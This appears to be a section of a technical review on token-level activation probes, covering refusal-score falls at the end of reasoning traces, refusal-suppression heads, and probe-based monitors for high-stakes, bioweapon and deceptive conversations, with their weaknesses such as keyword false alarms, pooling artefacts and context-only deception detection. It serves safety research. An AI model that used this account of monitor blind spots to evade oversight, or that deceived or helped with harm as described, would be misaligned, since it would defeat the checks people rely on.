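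| Request | Score before template | Raw score before | Raw score after | Score after template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 2.2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | −2.9 | −6.9 | 0.001 |

The refusal score seems to drop sharply for the harmful request and barely change for the harmless one, even though the template has the same effect on both. Plotting the raw scores would avoid this problem.

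The models that usually refuse are a better comparison because their scores are high enough to fall. But they have different activations, so their templates may affect the score differently.

The probe's training data shows that the template doesn't force the score down by itself. The data includes harmful requests that the model refused, scored at the last token of the same template. Refusals made up half the data, so an accuracy above 95% means that the probe classified at least 90% of them correctly. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and added the template immediately, the score fell less and the model refused more often, so the size of the fall depends on the preceding text. A fixed token can hold information about the text before it, as the colon before Claude's replies does.

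### What the high stretch measures

The low score at the end is easier to interpret than the high scores before it. In the probe's training data, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful requests, upcoming refusals or a mixture of the two. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, along directions found at different tokens. A high score during the trace may therefore show only that the model represents the request as harmful. Training the probe on harmful requests that the model answered, as well as those it refused, would help it distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

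The choice of the last layer also matters, because activations there are close to becoming a prediction of the next word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer probe for refusals in which a small Qwen model said it lacked the knowledge to answer. When the study passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, the 10 highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the most common opening of these refusals. Yin and colleagues' probe may similarly detect that the next word is "Sorry". If so, we would learn little more from the final score than from the first word of the answer.

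They found that the fall is larger in deeper layers, which fits this explanation. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that "sorry" first became the most likely next word at block 22 or 23 of 28, but notes that this doesn't identify where the model decides to refuse. In the middle of a trace, the next word rarely starts a refusal, so a high score there must have some other source.

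A boundary can also change how likely refusal words are without changing whether the model refuses. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), words such as "Sorry" become less likely in the deep layers at the start of thinking, and words such as "Okay" become more likely. This happens whether or not the model eventually refuses.

The middle of a trace seems to be a poor place to measure refusal in general. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance. At each point, they divided the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations by the scatter within the groups:

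J = ‖μ_refuse − μ_comply‖² / scatter

In all four models they tested, J was high at the first thinking token, low in the middle and high again at the end. Some of the dip may arise because wording varies more between traces in the middle, which increases the scatter. But the dip fits Kortukov and colleagues' finding that probes trained only on final answers did badly early in the reasoning.

### Was the outcome already settled?

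If the model switches from refusal to compliance at the template, restarting it from earlier in the trace should often lead to a refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by resampling two models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each model, they chose 32 prompts whose outcome varied between traces but hardly varied once the trace was fixed. They then restarted the model after successive sentences of the trace and had it finish the reasoning and answer 10 times from each point.

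In the DeepSeek model, most of the variation disappeared early in the trace, often after the first sentence, so the outcome was usually settled long before the template. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually. The prompts were deliberately unusual, so the result may not apply to requests that a model almost always answers.

Ri and colleagues also argue that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. They cut traces off at several points, sampled eight answers from each, and computed

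variation = 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the proportion of refusals. Coin flips would give an average of 0.875, but the average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace. If q were the same for every trace, at most about 5% of answers would have differed from the majority.

However, this measure doesn't rule out a late change. Suppose a model always refuses when the trace stops at 20% but always complies after the full trace. The variation is zero at both points, even though the outcome has reversed. In a more direct comparison, of answers with and without thinking, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, so thinking changed some outcomes. Yin and colleagues also found more refusals when they shortened the traces, which suggests that further thinking can move a model towards compliance.

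Even if the first sentence determines the outcome, it may do so by making it almost certain that particular attention heads will suppress refusal at the template. That suppression could still be essential, as could a "Wait" that the model was almost certain to write.

### Tracing the fall to attention heads

To look for such heads, Yin and colleagues took the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at the token where the fall occurs, and scored it separately:

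head score = w · Δh + b

Δh is what the head adds. The probe's offset b is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A small fraction of heads, scattered across the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. These are called refusal suppression heads.

This calculation measures only what a head adds directly to the final activation, so it misses heads that lower the score by influencing a later layer. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, a limitation noted in the paper.

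A head that adds a long vector will score far from zero along many directions, so a strongly negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the head specialises in refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) controls for this when measuring how strongly attention and feed-forward blocks push towards refusal words. It divides each result by the median for 16 control sets of unrelated words, so a ratio near 1 means the block has no preference for refusal. Scoring each head along random directions would be a similar check here.

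### What removing the heads changed

Yin and colleagues then set the outputs of these heads to zero and rescaled the result to keep its length stable. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. They had chosen the heads for lowering that score, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three heads contribute −1.5 each to the raw score and everything else contributes 2.5, for a total of −2 and a refusal score of 0.12. If nothing else changes, removing the three heads raises the raw score to 2.5 and the refusal score to 0.92, whether or not the model will refuse.

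The effect on the answers is more informative. Removing 3% of the heads (about 31 in the Llama model, if the 3% is of all its heads) reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the unmodified models' rates were 32.0% for Llama and 31.2% for Qwen.

But Yin and colleagues don't report removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. This control is important because damage can also make a model look safer, since a safety classifier counted harmful answers and incoherent text usually wouldn't count as one. They removed only 1% and 3% of the heads in this test because removing more can make the model's text incoherent. They also treat every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal, and they don't report whether the altered models refuse more harmless requests. Testing the altered models' general ability and their responses to harmless requests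 would show whether the heads suppress refusal in particular.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) provides an example of the missing control. Removing heads that push Llama-3.1-8B towards a particular letter on multiple-choice questions raised the estimated probability of refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left the probability close to its original value. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested both removing heads and copying their outputs into other prompts. Removing heads linked to a shared refusal direction lowered the score along it, and copying their outputs raised it, in each case by more than doing the same with random heads. The study doesn't claim to have found the complete mechanism.

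Neither study repeats the original ablation at the end of a reasoning trace. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also links attention heads to misalignment, but it studies misalignment that emerges as reasoning ability increases.

Yin and colleagues also used the fall to select training data. They fine-tuned the models on only the 700 examples with the largest fall, out of about 40,000 safety-training examples. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench dropped to 5.0% for the Llama model and 3.0% for the Qwen model, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full dataset. But they don't report results for 700 random examples, so the benefit may come mostly from safety training itself rather than from choosing examples by the size of the fall.

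### Why this is stronger evidence than steering

Steering along the probe's direction wouldn't explain why the refusal score falls at the end of the trace. It might make the model refuse more often, but it might work equally well in a model whose score never falls.

Tracing starts from the fall and identifies parts of the model that contribute to it. Removing those parts takes away something the model computed while processing the request, whereas steering adds a vector whose size the researcher chooses. If the final score recovers after the removal and the model refuses, the fall and the harmful answer probably share a cause. Together with the random-head control, this result would be good evidence that the fall is connected to the model's behaviour.

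The fall in refusal score may not produce the answer, even if both have the same cause. The same heads might make a helpful opening more likely and lower the refusal score only as a side effect. To test this, a researcher could remove only the part of each head's output that lies along the probe's direction. Ablation can understate a head's role because other parts of the model may compensate for its absence, as the paper notes.

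The location of the effect is also uncertain. Yin and colleagues don't mention restricting the ablation to the template. If they also removed the heads during the reasoning, the model may have written a different trace, which could have changed the answer before the template appeared. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B changed refusal much more often when the model could rewrite its trace than when the trace was fixed. Keeping the trace fixed and removing the heads only at the template tokens would test whether their effect occurs where the score falls.

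## Token scores in monitors for deception and harmful intent

Yin and colleagues used a refusal score to study why models fail to refuse. Developers can also use token scores to monitor a model as it runs, for example to stop it from helping someone build a weapon. A monitor has to turn the whole curve into one decision, so its results depend heavily on the pooling rule. It can also work well without identifying a cause, because a score that is high in harmful conversations and low in harmless ones is useful even if it only responds to the words in the text.

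### Choosing a pooling rule

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those where someone needs medical advice. For training, they used Llama-3.3-70B's activations on messages written by GPT-4o, taken from layer 31 of 80. They then tested the probes on six other datasets. The next table lists the six pooling rules they compared and shows each applied to two invented 100-token texts.

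| Pooling rule | Calculation | One early token scores 10, the rest 0 | Every token scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores | 0.1 | 1 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 10 | 1 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens | 0.25 | 1 |
| Softmax | Average with weights proportional to eˢ, where s is the score | 9.96 | 1 |
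| Attention | Average with weights that the probe learns separately | Between 0 and 10 | 1 |

The maximum and softmax rules rank the first text higher, while the mean, last-token and rolling rules rank the second higher. Either ranking could be right, because a single sentence may contain the dangerous request, or the danger may be clear only from the whole conversation.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best in the tests, with small differences between them. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on every part of a conversation. The two maximum rules nearly matched the best probes on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to show that the stakes are high.

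*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. On real conversations, logistic probes for high stakes had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling, 0.755 with attention pooling and 0.686 at the last token (0.5 is chance). But for sycophancy, the last token did best, with a difference-of-means probe scoring 0.879 there and 0.802 with mean pooling. The sycophantic and honest replies in that test followed the same template, such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", and differed only at the end, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference.

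A monitor with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when the conversations it looks for are rare. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of those and 990 others, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

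They therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and having a language model read the uncertain cases. In their tests, they sent the language model the conversations with scores closest to the median. That works when half of the conversations are high-stakes, as in their data. If only 1% are, the median conversation is almost certainly harmless, and the uncertain cases are near the top of the ranking. A monitor could send the top 1% instead, but it would then send 1% of conversations even when all of them were harmless. The language model would have to recognise, for example, that a story merely describes the danger.

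### When the highest token does not decide

An attention probe calculates a concept score and a weight for every token. A plot of the concept scores alone can therefore mislead readers about what produced the probe's final output.

McKenzie and colleagues show this with a message about a signal jammer. The concept score was high on "jammer", but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and it classified the message as low-stakes. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

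| Token | Concept score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| jammer | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| research | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| purposes | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% probability of high stakes. The concept curve peaks at "jammer", but the other two words determine the result, as a plot of the contributions would show.

McKenzie and colleagues also removed words to test their effect on the probe. The probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed "emergency".

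### Keywords in harmless biology questions

Single words are especially likely to cause false alarms in monitors for biological and chemical weapons, because experts use the same vocabulary for legitimate work. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that pooling makes this worse. Their training data has only one label per conversation, so the probe has to learn which tokens matter. If training puts most of the weight on the highest scores, the probe can do well by responding to a few alarming words.

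The choice of harmless examples greatly affected the results. One test used ordinary conversations as the harmless examples, while in the other, both the harmful and the harmless examples were about biology. Both tests measured AUROC only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, where random guessing would score about 2%.

| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless examples from ordinary conversations | All examples about biology |
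|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 93.4% | 19.6% |
| He and colleagues' method | 96.0% | 68.3% |

The first probe almost certainly relied heavily on vocabulary or topic. The harmful examples also differed between the tests, so vocabulary may not explain the whole drop.

A second test measured the effect of keywords more directly. He and colleagues took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put each into 12 harmless contexts, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. They kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. So did a language model fine-tuned to classify the text, which means the problem isn't specific to probes.

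The method reduces the influence of isolated words by averaging the token scores over every 16-token window and training the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows. It also penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations. Across the biology tests for Llama, training on the eight highest windows raised the low-false-alarm measure to 78.8%, from 65.4% with an earlier method, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2%. On the keyword prompts, the complete method improved ordinary AUROC by only 1.5 percentage points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

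He and colleagues say that the eight-window rule requires several windows to support a verdict, but their formula allows those windows to overlap. One token with a score of 16 adds 1 to each of the 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest windows may all score highly because of the same token. The rule clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence.

In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. Only the earlier method raised a false alarm. But most of the probes failed on questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. These conversations are about spreading disease from beginning to end, so looking for sustained evidence doesn't help.

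In He and colleagues' token plots, a token's height is the share of harmful conversations whose highest score is below that token's score. If "Neo-Ebola" had a height of 0.6, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the novelist would miss 60% of harmful conversations. The plots therefore show how much detection a monitor would lose by ignoring a false peak. But they don't show differences between low scores, because any token that scores below the highest score of every harmful conversation has a height of zero.

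### A peak that moves and fades

Before plotting, He and colleagues smooth the curve exponentially. Each smoothed score combines 10% of the new score with 90% of the previous smoothed one:

rₜ = 0.1 sₜ + 0.9 rₜ₋₁

If one token scores 10 and all the others score 0, the smoothed score is 1 at that token, then 0.9, then 0.81. It halves about every 6.6 tokens, since ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6. If the score instead stays at 10, the smoothed score takes 22 tokens to rise above 9. Smoothing therefore favours sustained evidence, but it also spreads a single token's score over many later tokens, which can look like a lingering state.

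The token plots use this calculation, while the monitor first averages the scores over the last 16 tokens and then smooths the averages. This moves the peak:

| Tokens after the score of 10 | Smoothing alone | 16-token average, then smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the curve peaks 15 tokens after the word that caused it, perhaps in the next sentence, so intervening at the peak would test the wrong token.

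He and colleagues tried giving the new score a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and 0.1 detected harm best. So the setting that was best for detection was also the one that spread a single word's effect over the most tokens. Fortunately, a researcher who has the full smoothed curve can recover the original scores:

sₜ = (rₜ − 0.9 rₜ₋₁) / 0.1

For the values 0, 1 and 0.9, this gives scores of 10 and 0 for the second and third tokens.

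### A running maximum remembers the prompt

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* uses a curve to predict, from a user's request and the model's reasoning, whether the answer will be harmful. Its results for different pooling rules changed between versions. In the first version, from May 2026, average and last-token pooling were close to chance, while maximum pooling reached around 95% AUROC. In the current version, average AUROC is 92.5% for maximum pooling, 91.3% for average pooling and 72.0% for last-token pooling.

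The first version said the gap was large because averaging dilutes a brief signal in a long trace. The revised gap of 1.2 percentage points no longer supports this explanation. Dilution also doesn't easily explain one of the original results. An average-pooled probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 33.6%, so it usually ranked harmful cases below harmless ones. Dilution alone would more likely move the AUROC towards 50%.

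"Maximum pooling" here also differs from the rule that McKenzie and colleagues tested. Their rule takes the highest token score. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* instead takes a running maximum of each coordinate of a small network's output, and only then computes a score:

uₜ = coordinate-by-coordinate maximum of the vectors up to token t  
sₜ = w · uₜ + b

The study does this at 12 or more layers and combines the results into a probability. A simplified example uses one layer, vectors with two coordinates, w = (1, −1) and b = 0:

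| Token | Its vector | Score of the token alone | Maximums so far | Plotted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 4 | (5, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0 | (5, 1) | 4 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | −3 | (5, 4) | 1 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0 | (5, 4) | 1 |

The curve stays at 4 on the third token, although that token is neutral. It falls on the fourth because the second coordinate, which counts against the concept, reaches a new maximum. The 5 from the second token remains part of every later score. The plotted value may also differ from every individual token's score. It ends at 1, while the tokens alone score 0, 4, 0, −3 and 0.

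The maximums also carry over from the user's request into the model's reasoning, so an alarming word in the request can still affect the score thousands of tokens later. On average, the plotted probability of harm drops where the reasoning begins when the final answer is safe. This drop may be a useful sign, but it does not mean that the alarming signal from the request is gone from the score.

A running maximum also makes long curves smoother, whatever they measure. If a coordinate's values were independent random numbers, the chance that token t sets a new maximum would be 1/t. Each layer's vector has 256 coordinates, so about 26 would change at the 10th token. By the 1,000th token, one coordinate would change about every four tokens. At least part of the stability that the study presents as an advantage of pooling would therefore appear even in noise.

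### What the shape of the curve adds

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* also summarises each curve with features such as its slope, variance and drop from its peak. A second classifier uses these features to predict what the model will do. The study tested 112 combinations across four safety datasets and seven models. In the 34 where the original probe's AUROC was below 70%, the extra features raised it by an average of 21.7 percentage points.

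This is good evidence that the full curve can contain useful information that is missing from its final value. But the second classifier also had the advantage of learning from examples labelled with the model's actual behaviour, while the original probe learned from labels that came with existing datasets. The second classifier could also learn to correct a probe that ranks cases the wrong way round. One probe for maths errors had an AUROC of 31%, so reversing its scores would give 69% without using the shape of the curve. Training a classifier on the final value alone would show how much the shape adds.

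For harmful answers, the most predictive features mostly described where the curve ended, and one of them was its final value, which is the original probe's prediction. For maths errors, the best features described how much the curve fluctuated, and the first 5% of the reasoning was nearly enough to predict an error. This makes it unlikely that the classifier relies on detecting one decisive mistake. An early difference between easy and hard problems could produce the same result.

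The results also do not establish that activations contain more information than the text. A language model that predicted from the reasoning alone whether the answer would be harmful reached an AUROC of at most 84%, well below the best probes, but the probes also had the user's request. The language model could also answer only "safe" or "harmful", which gives less information for ranking cases than a probability does. A fairer comparison would give the language model the same text as the probes and ask for a graded score.

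The probe may recognise harmful content in the request and reasoning, which then happens to predict a harmful answer. Its training data makes this plausible, because the study inserted existing conversations into a fixed template and labelled them by whether their content was harmful. In the first version, training on the model's own reasoning gave only slightly better results.

### Finding the tokens behind a verdict

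To explain an alarm, a researcher can trace the verdict back through the pooling rule. With mean pooling, each token contributes its score divided by the number of tokens. With maximum pooling of scores, the highest token decides, so a sink can trigger the alarm by itself. With exponential smoothing, the token k positions back contributes

0.1 × 0.9ᵏ × its score

When a monitor takes the maximum of each coordinate separately, the researcher records which token set each maximum and adds up each token's weighted values. In the two-coordinate example, the second token contributed 5 and the fourth contributed −4, for a final score of 1. The fourth token would be easy to overlook in the plotted curve because the curve doesn't peak there.

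These calculations identify the tokens that produced the monitor's verdict. Those tokens are worth inspecting more closely, but they didn't necessarily influence the model's answer, because the model doesn't use the monitor's pooling rule to choose its next word.

### The same words under two descriptions

Deception is harder to monitor than dangerous topics because the monitor should react when the model deceives someone, but not when the model honestly explains a fraud or summarises a story about a liar.

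*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows a token heatmap for a probe trained on pairs of identical statements. The prompt describes the model as honest for one statement in each pair and as deceptive for the other. The probe scores the two statements differently, so its scores depend on context. But that context includes the word "deceptive", and attention could carry information about that word forward even if the model has no intention to deceive.

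A separate test used 54 examples in which identical answers were true or false depending on the situation. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992, so it could separate the two without any difference in the answer's wording. But in one pair, where the model tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, the model is also told in the deceptive version that it will receive a high reward for making the sale. The probe could be detecting this pressure instead of the lie.

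In a third test, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers used different words. The best AUROC fell to 0.706. A probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached 0.964 on the same test with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may explain much of the difference.

These tests compare honest answers with deceptive ones, but they don't measure how the probe scores honest text about deception. Zou and colleagues' lie detector, for example, flagged a truthful report that mentioned lying. A direct test would add honest summaries of fraud trials and lies that contain no suspicious words. If the summaries scored higher than the lies, the probe would be responding to the topic.

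### Good detection, weak steering

The same study tested whether the directions that detect a concept also influence the model. It added each direction to the model's activations on a transcript without the concept, then asked the model whether the concept was present. An effect of 0 means the model's judgement didn't change, and 1 means it changed as much as it would for a transcript that contained the concept. The table gives results for mean-pooled probes at twice the standard steering strength.

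| Concept and test data | Direction | Detection AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, real conversations | Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| High stakes, real conversations | Difference of means | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.04 |
| Deception, role-play | Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.35 |

For both concepts, the better detector had a much smaller effect. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness and sentiment. On the 54 deception examples, the logistic direction detected deception with an AUROC of 0.974, but adding it made the model slightly less likely to judge the transcript deceptive.

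The difference-of-means direction had a larger effect on the model's judgement but hardly changed its replies. When the study steered replies in the high-stakes conversations, a second model rated how seriously the replies treated the situation, and the average rating rose from 1.7 to at most 2.4 out of 10. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody compared the ratings with human judgements. Still, a direction that changes how a model describes a situation may not change how it acts.

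The layer where a concept is easiest to detect can also differ from the layer where steering has the most effect. The study detected high stakes at layer 20 of Llama's 32 layers, where the difference-of-means probe did best on the training data, but steering with the same kind of direction had its largest effect at layers 6 to 10. A curve from layer 20 may show the concept clearly after earlier layers have already shaped the model's judgement. Intervening on a peak at layer 20 could therefore have little effect, even if the monitor had correctly identified the conversation as high-stakes.

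## Testing whether a peak marks a causal event

A peak that is useful for monitoring may still have no effect on what the model writes next. Tests using only transcripts and scores can show that a peak has an ordinary explanation, or that it predicts the outcome. To show that the peak affected the outcome, a researcher has to change the activations at the peak without changing the others.

### Predicting the score from the words

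The weakest test asks how much of the peak the text alone can explain. The researcher trains a separate model on other transcripts to predict the concept score from the text, then subtracts its prediction:

remainderₜ = scoreₜ − score predicted from the text up to token t

The predictor should take as input all the text up to and including token t. Word counts make a weak predictor because they would not capture the rising Tylenol dose. An embedding of the whole passage is a harder baseline to beat.

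If the remainder is close to zero, the text explains the peak and the curve adds little to a careful reading, though the activation may still influence the output. If the remainder is large, the score depends on something the predictor didn't capture, which could be a hidden state or just a subtle point in the text.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared a probe's evidence with vocabulary in this spirit. Their linear probes identify which of 16 relations a sentence expresses, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. The probe reads the outputs of attention heads just before the model writes the second name. Each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so they could split the probe's verdict into a contribution from each token j:

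TokenScore(j) = Σₘ Δwₘ xₘ(j)

Here xₘ(j) is the part of the probe's input m that came from token j, and Δwₘ is the weight the probe gives this input in favour of the predicted relation over the others. In a sentence about a bridge, the score was high on "crosses" but also on "Bridge", which often appears with the relation but doesn't state it.

Popovič and Färber then scored how characteristic each token was of the predicted relation. The rank correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.095 to 0.115 in the four models. Just 5% to 8% of the probes' errors closely followed the characteristic words. They conclude that vocabulary contributes to the probe's decisions but doesn't dominate them.

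However, nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words. That would suggest the probe relied heavily on these words if they made up a tenth of all tokens, but it would be expected by chance if they made up half. The word scores also came from only five example sentences per relation, so revealing words that didn't occur in those sentences didn't count, and a better text baseline might explain more. Popovič and Färber also point out that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's own computation.

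### Allowing for chance

A peak may also stand out only because the researcher looked in many places. With 171 emotion vectors and a text of 1,000 tokens, there are 171,000 scores. If they were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above average, so the expected number of such peaks is

171 × 1,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 231

To have only about a 5% chance of finding a single false peak, the researcher would need a threshold of about five standard deviations.

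Real scores are not independent, which doesn't change the expected number of false peaks but makes them occur together. If the vectors for several related emotions are similar, their scores will tend to peak at the same token, so four such peaks may be little more evidence than one. Scores can also have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, as they do at attention sinks.

Measuring the chance level is therefore better than calculating it. One way to measure it is to score the same text along random directions, as Hollowell did. But activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction may miss the ones that matter for a concept vector.

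Shuffled labels are a closer comparison. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "desperate" and "not desperate" to the training texts, recomputes the vector and scores the text again. Every shuffled vector comes from the same texts, layer and recipe. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffled vectors with a peak at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled vectors)

If none of 999 shuffled vectors matches the real peak, p is 0.001. A researcher who found the peak by searching the whole text should compare it with each shuffled vector's highest peak anywhere in the text. If the desperate texts were longer than the others, the real vector may partly measure length, but shuffling can't reveal this because it also removes the difference in length.

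These controls rule out a peak that almost any vector would have produced. They say nothing about whether the model uses the activation.

### Comparing successes with failures

The next step is to check whether the peak also appears when the behaviour doesn't.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. The study added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model detected 242 of the concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. The study then tested whether the output of each of the 50 attention heads with the largest estimated influence on the choice between "Yes" and "No" helped a linear probe tell the two groups of concepts apart. On average, the probe's accuracy changed by −0.1%, with an uncertainty of 0.3%, so the heads' outputs did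 not measurably help explain why the model detects some concepts and misses others. A plot of one of these heads responding to "bread" might still be mistaken for the mechanism of detection.

In the same study, detection depended on features that promote the answer "No", although those that promote "Yes" were the more obvious candidates. The study identified the 200 features in the feed-forward blocks that most strongly promote "Yes". Resetting them to their values without an injection barely changed the detection rate, and copying their values from a run with an injection into one without produced almost no detection. Resetting the top-ranked "No" features cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, and copying their values into runs without an injection raised it to as much as 25.1%. An injected concept evidently gets reported when it switches off the model's default "No".

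Comparing successes with failures can also make a real cause look unimportant. The top-ranked "No" feature's activation had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection. If an identical peak occurred in every run and raised the probability of cheating from 10% to 50%, the comparison would find no difference between the honest and dishonest runs, even though the peak caused most of the cheating.

If the peaks do differ between the groups, the difference may still be a by-product of something earlier in the text.

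### Editing the peak and nothing else

To test whether a peak marks a cause, the researcher keeps the text up to the peak fixed, changes the activation at the peak, and has the model continue many times. The edit changes only the component along the concept vector, as in the party story, and reduces it by c, the amount by which the peak's score exceeds an ordinary score. It helps to first resample from just before and just after the peak.

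The edited activation has to stay in place while the model writes the rest of the text, so that later tokens attend to it instead of the original. Several layers may also need editing, because a later layer can restore the component by copying it from earlier tokens.

The result needs two comparisons. One repeats the subtraction at a token without a peak, roughly matched for word type, distance from the decision and the model's uncertainty at that point.

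effect specific to the peak = change after editing the peak − change after the same edit at the matched token

The same subtraction pushes the matched token's score below normal, so the subtraction's effect may be unusual too. The researcher can check this by adding c at the matched token instead. If the behaviour then becomes more frequent, the height of the score probably matters.

The other comparison is a change at the peak of the same length but in a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction clearly mattered when they steered three models towards answering "I don't know". They compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the models' next-token predictions on neutral text. Among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated when asked again, steering in the concept's direction turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% into "I don't know",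 compared with 7%, 9% and 1% for a random direction.

But some wrong answers also became correct. Among questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly, this happened in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. There is therefore no good evidence that steering helped the models retrieve the fact. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions each.

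Steering at every token can't replace an edit at the peak, because it measures only the combined effect of steering all the tokens, as in the log-odds example for blackmail. The individual effects may not sum to that combined effect, because the model writes different text under steering and then responds to that text.

The studies behind the curves for desperation, refusal and the Assistant Axis do not report comparing an edit at the peak or fall with an equal edit elsewhere. Researchers did make patches at line breaks in rhyming couplets and edits at commas in film reviews, but they chose those tokens because they were punctuation, not because a concept score peaked there.

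Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared steering at selected tokens with steering at an equal number of random ones. Before each new token, they estimated how much adding a concept vector at each earlier token would raise the probability of words that express the concept. They then added the vector only at the quarter of tokens with the highest estimates. This gave a better combination of concept expression and fluency than steering at random tokens in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. Steering at the quarter with the lowest estimates did 15.5% worse than steering at random tokens.

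The effect of a vector therefore depends heavily on which tokens the researcher adds it to. But Shafran and Geva selected tokens by predicted effect, and a token with a high concept score may not have a high predicted effect. Repeating the experiment with tokens ranked by concept score would show whether peaks are good places to intervene.

### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

The effect of a push along a concept vector depends on what later layers do with it. Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small push into three factors:

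change in probability of concept words ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the model's next-token logits, whichever tokens they belong to. Alignment is the correlation between the tokens that the push favours and the words that express the concept, so it can be negative. Responsiveness depends on the probability q that the next token is already a concept word:

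responsiveness = √(q(1 − q))

This quantity is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and 0.01 at q = 0.0001. The same push has a fiftieth of the effect at the lower q because the context makes the concept very unlikely.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own vector could make that concept's words less likely. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular.

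One of their prompts reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimated how much adding a vector for "green" at each token would raise the probability of "green" as the answer. The last token had the highest capacity, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect at "green", seven tokens earlier, was 3.2 times as large as at the last token. So the best place to intervene can be well before the model gives its answer.

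Capacity also helps to explain why probes steer badly. In each context, the model's output was sensitive to effectively only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, including ones that hardly affect the output. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 most influential directions, median concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

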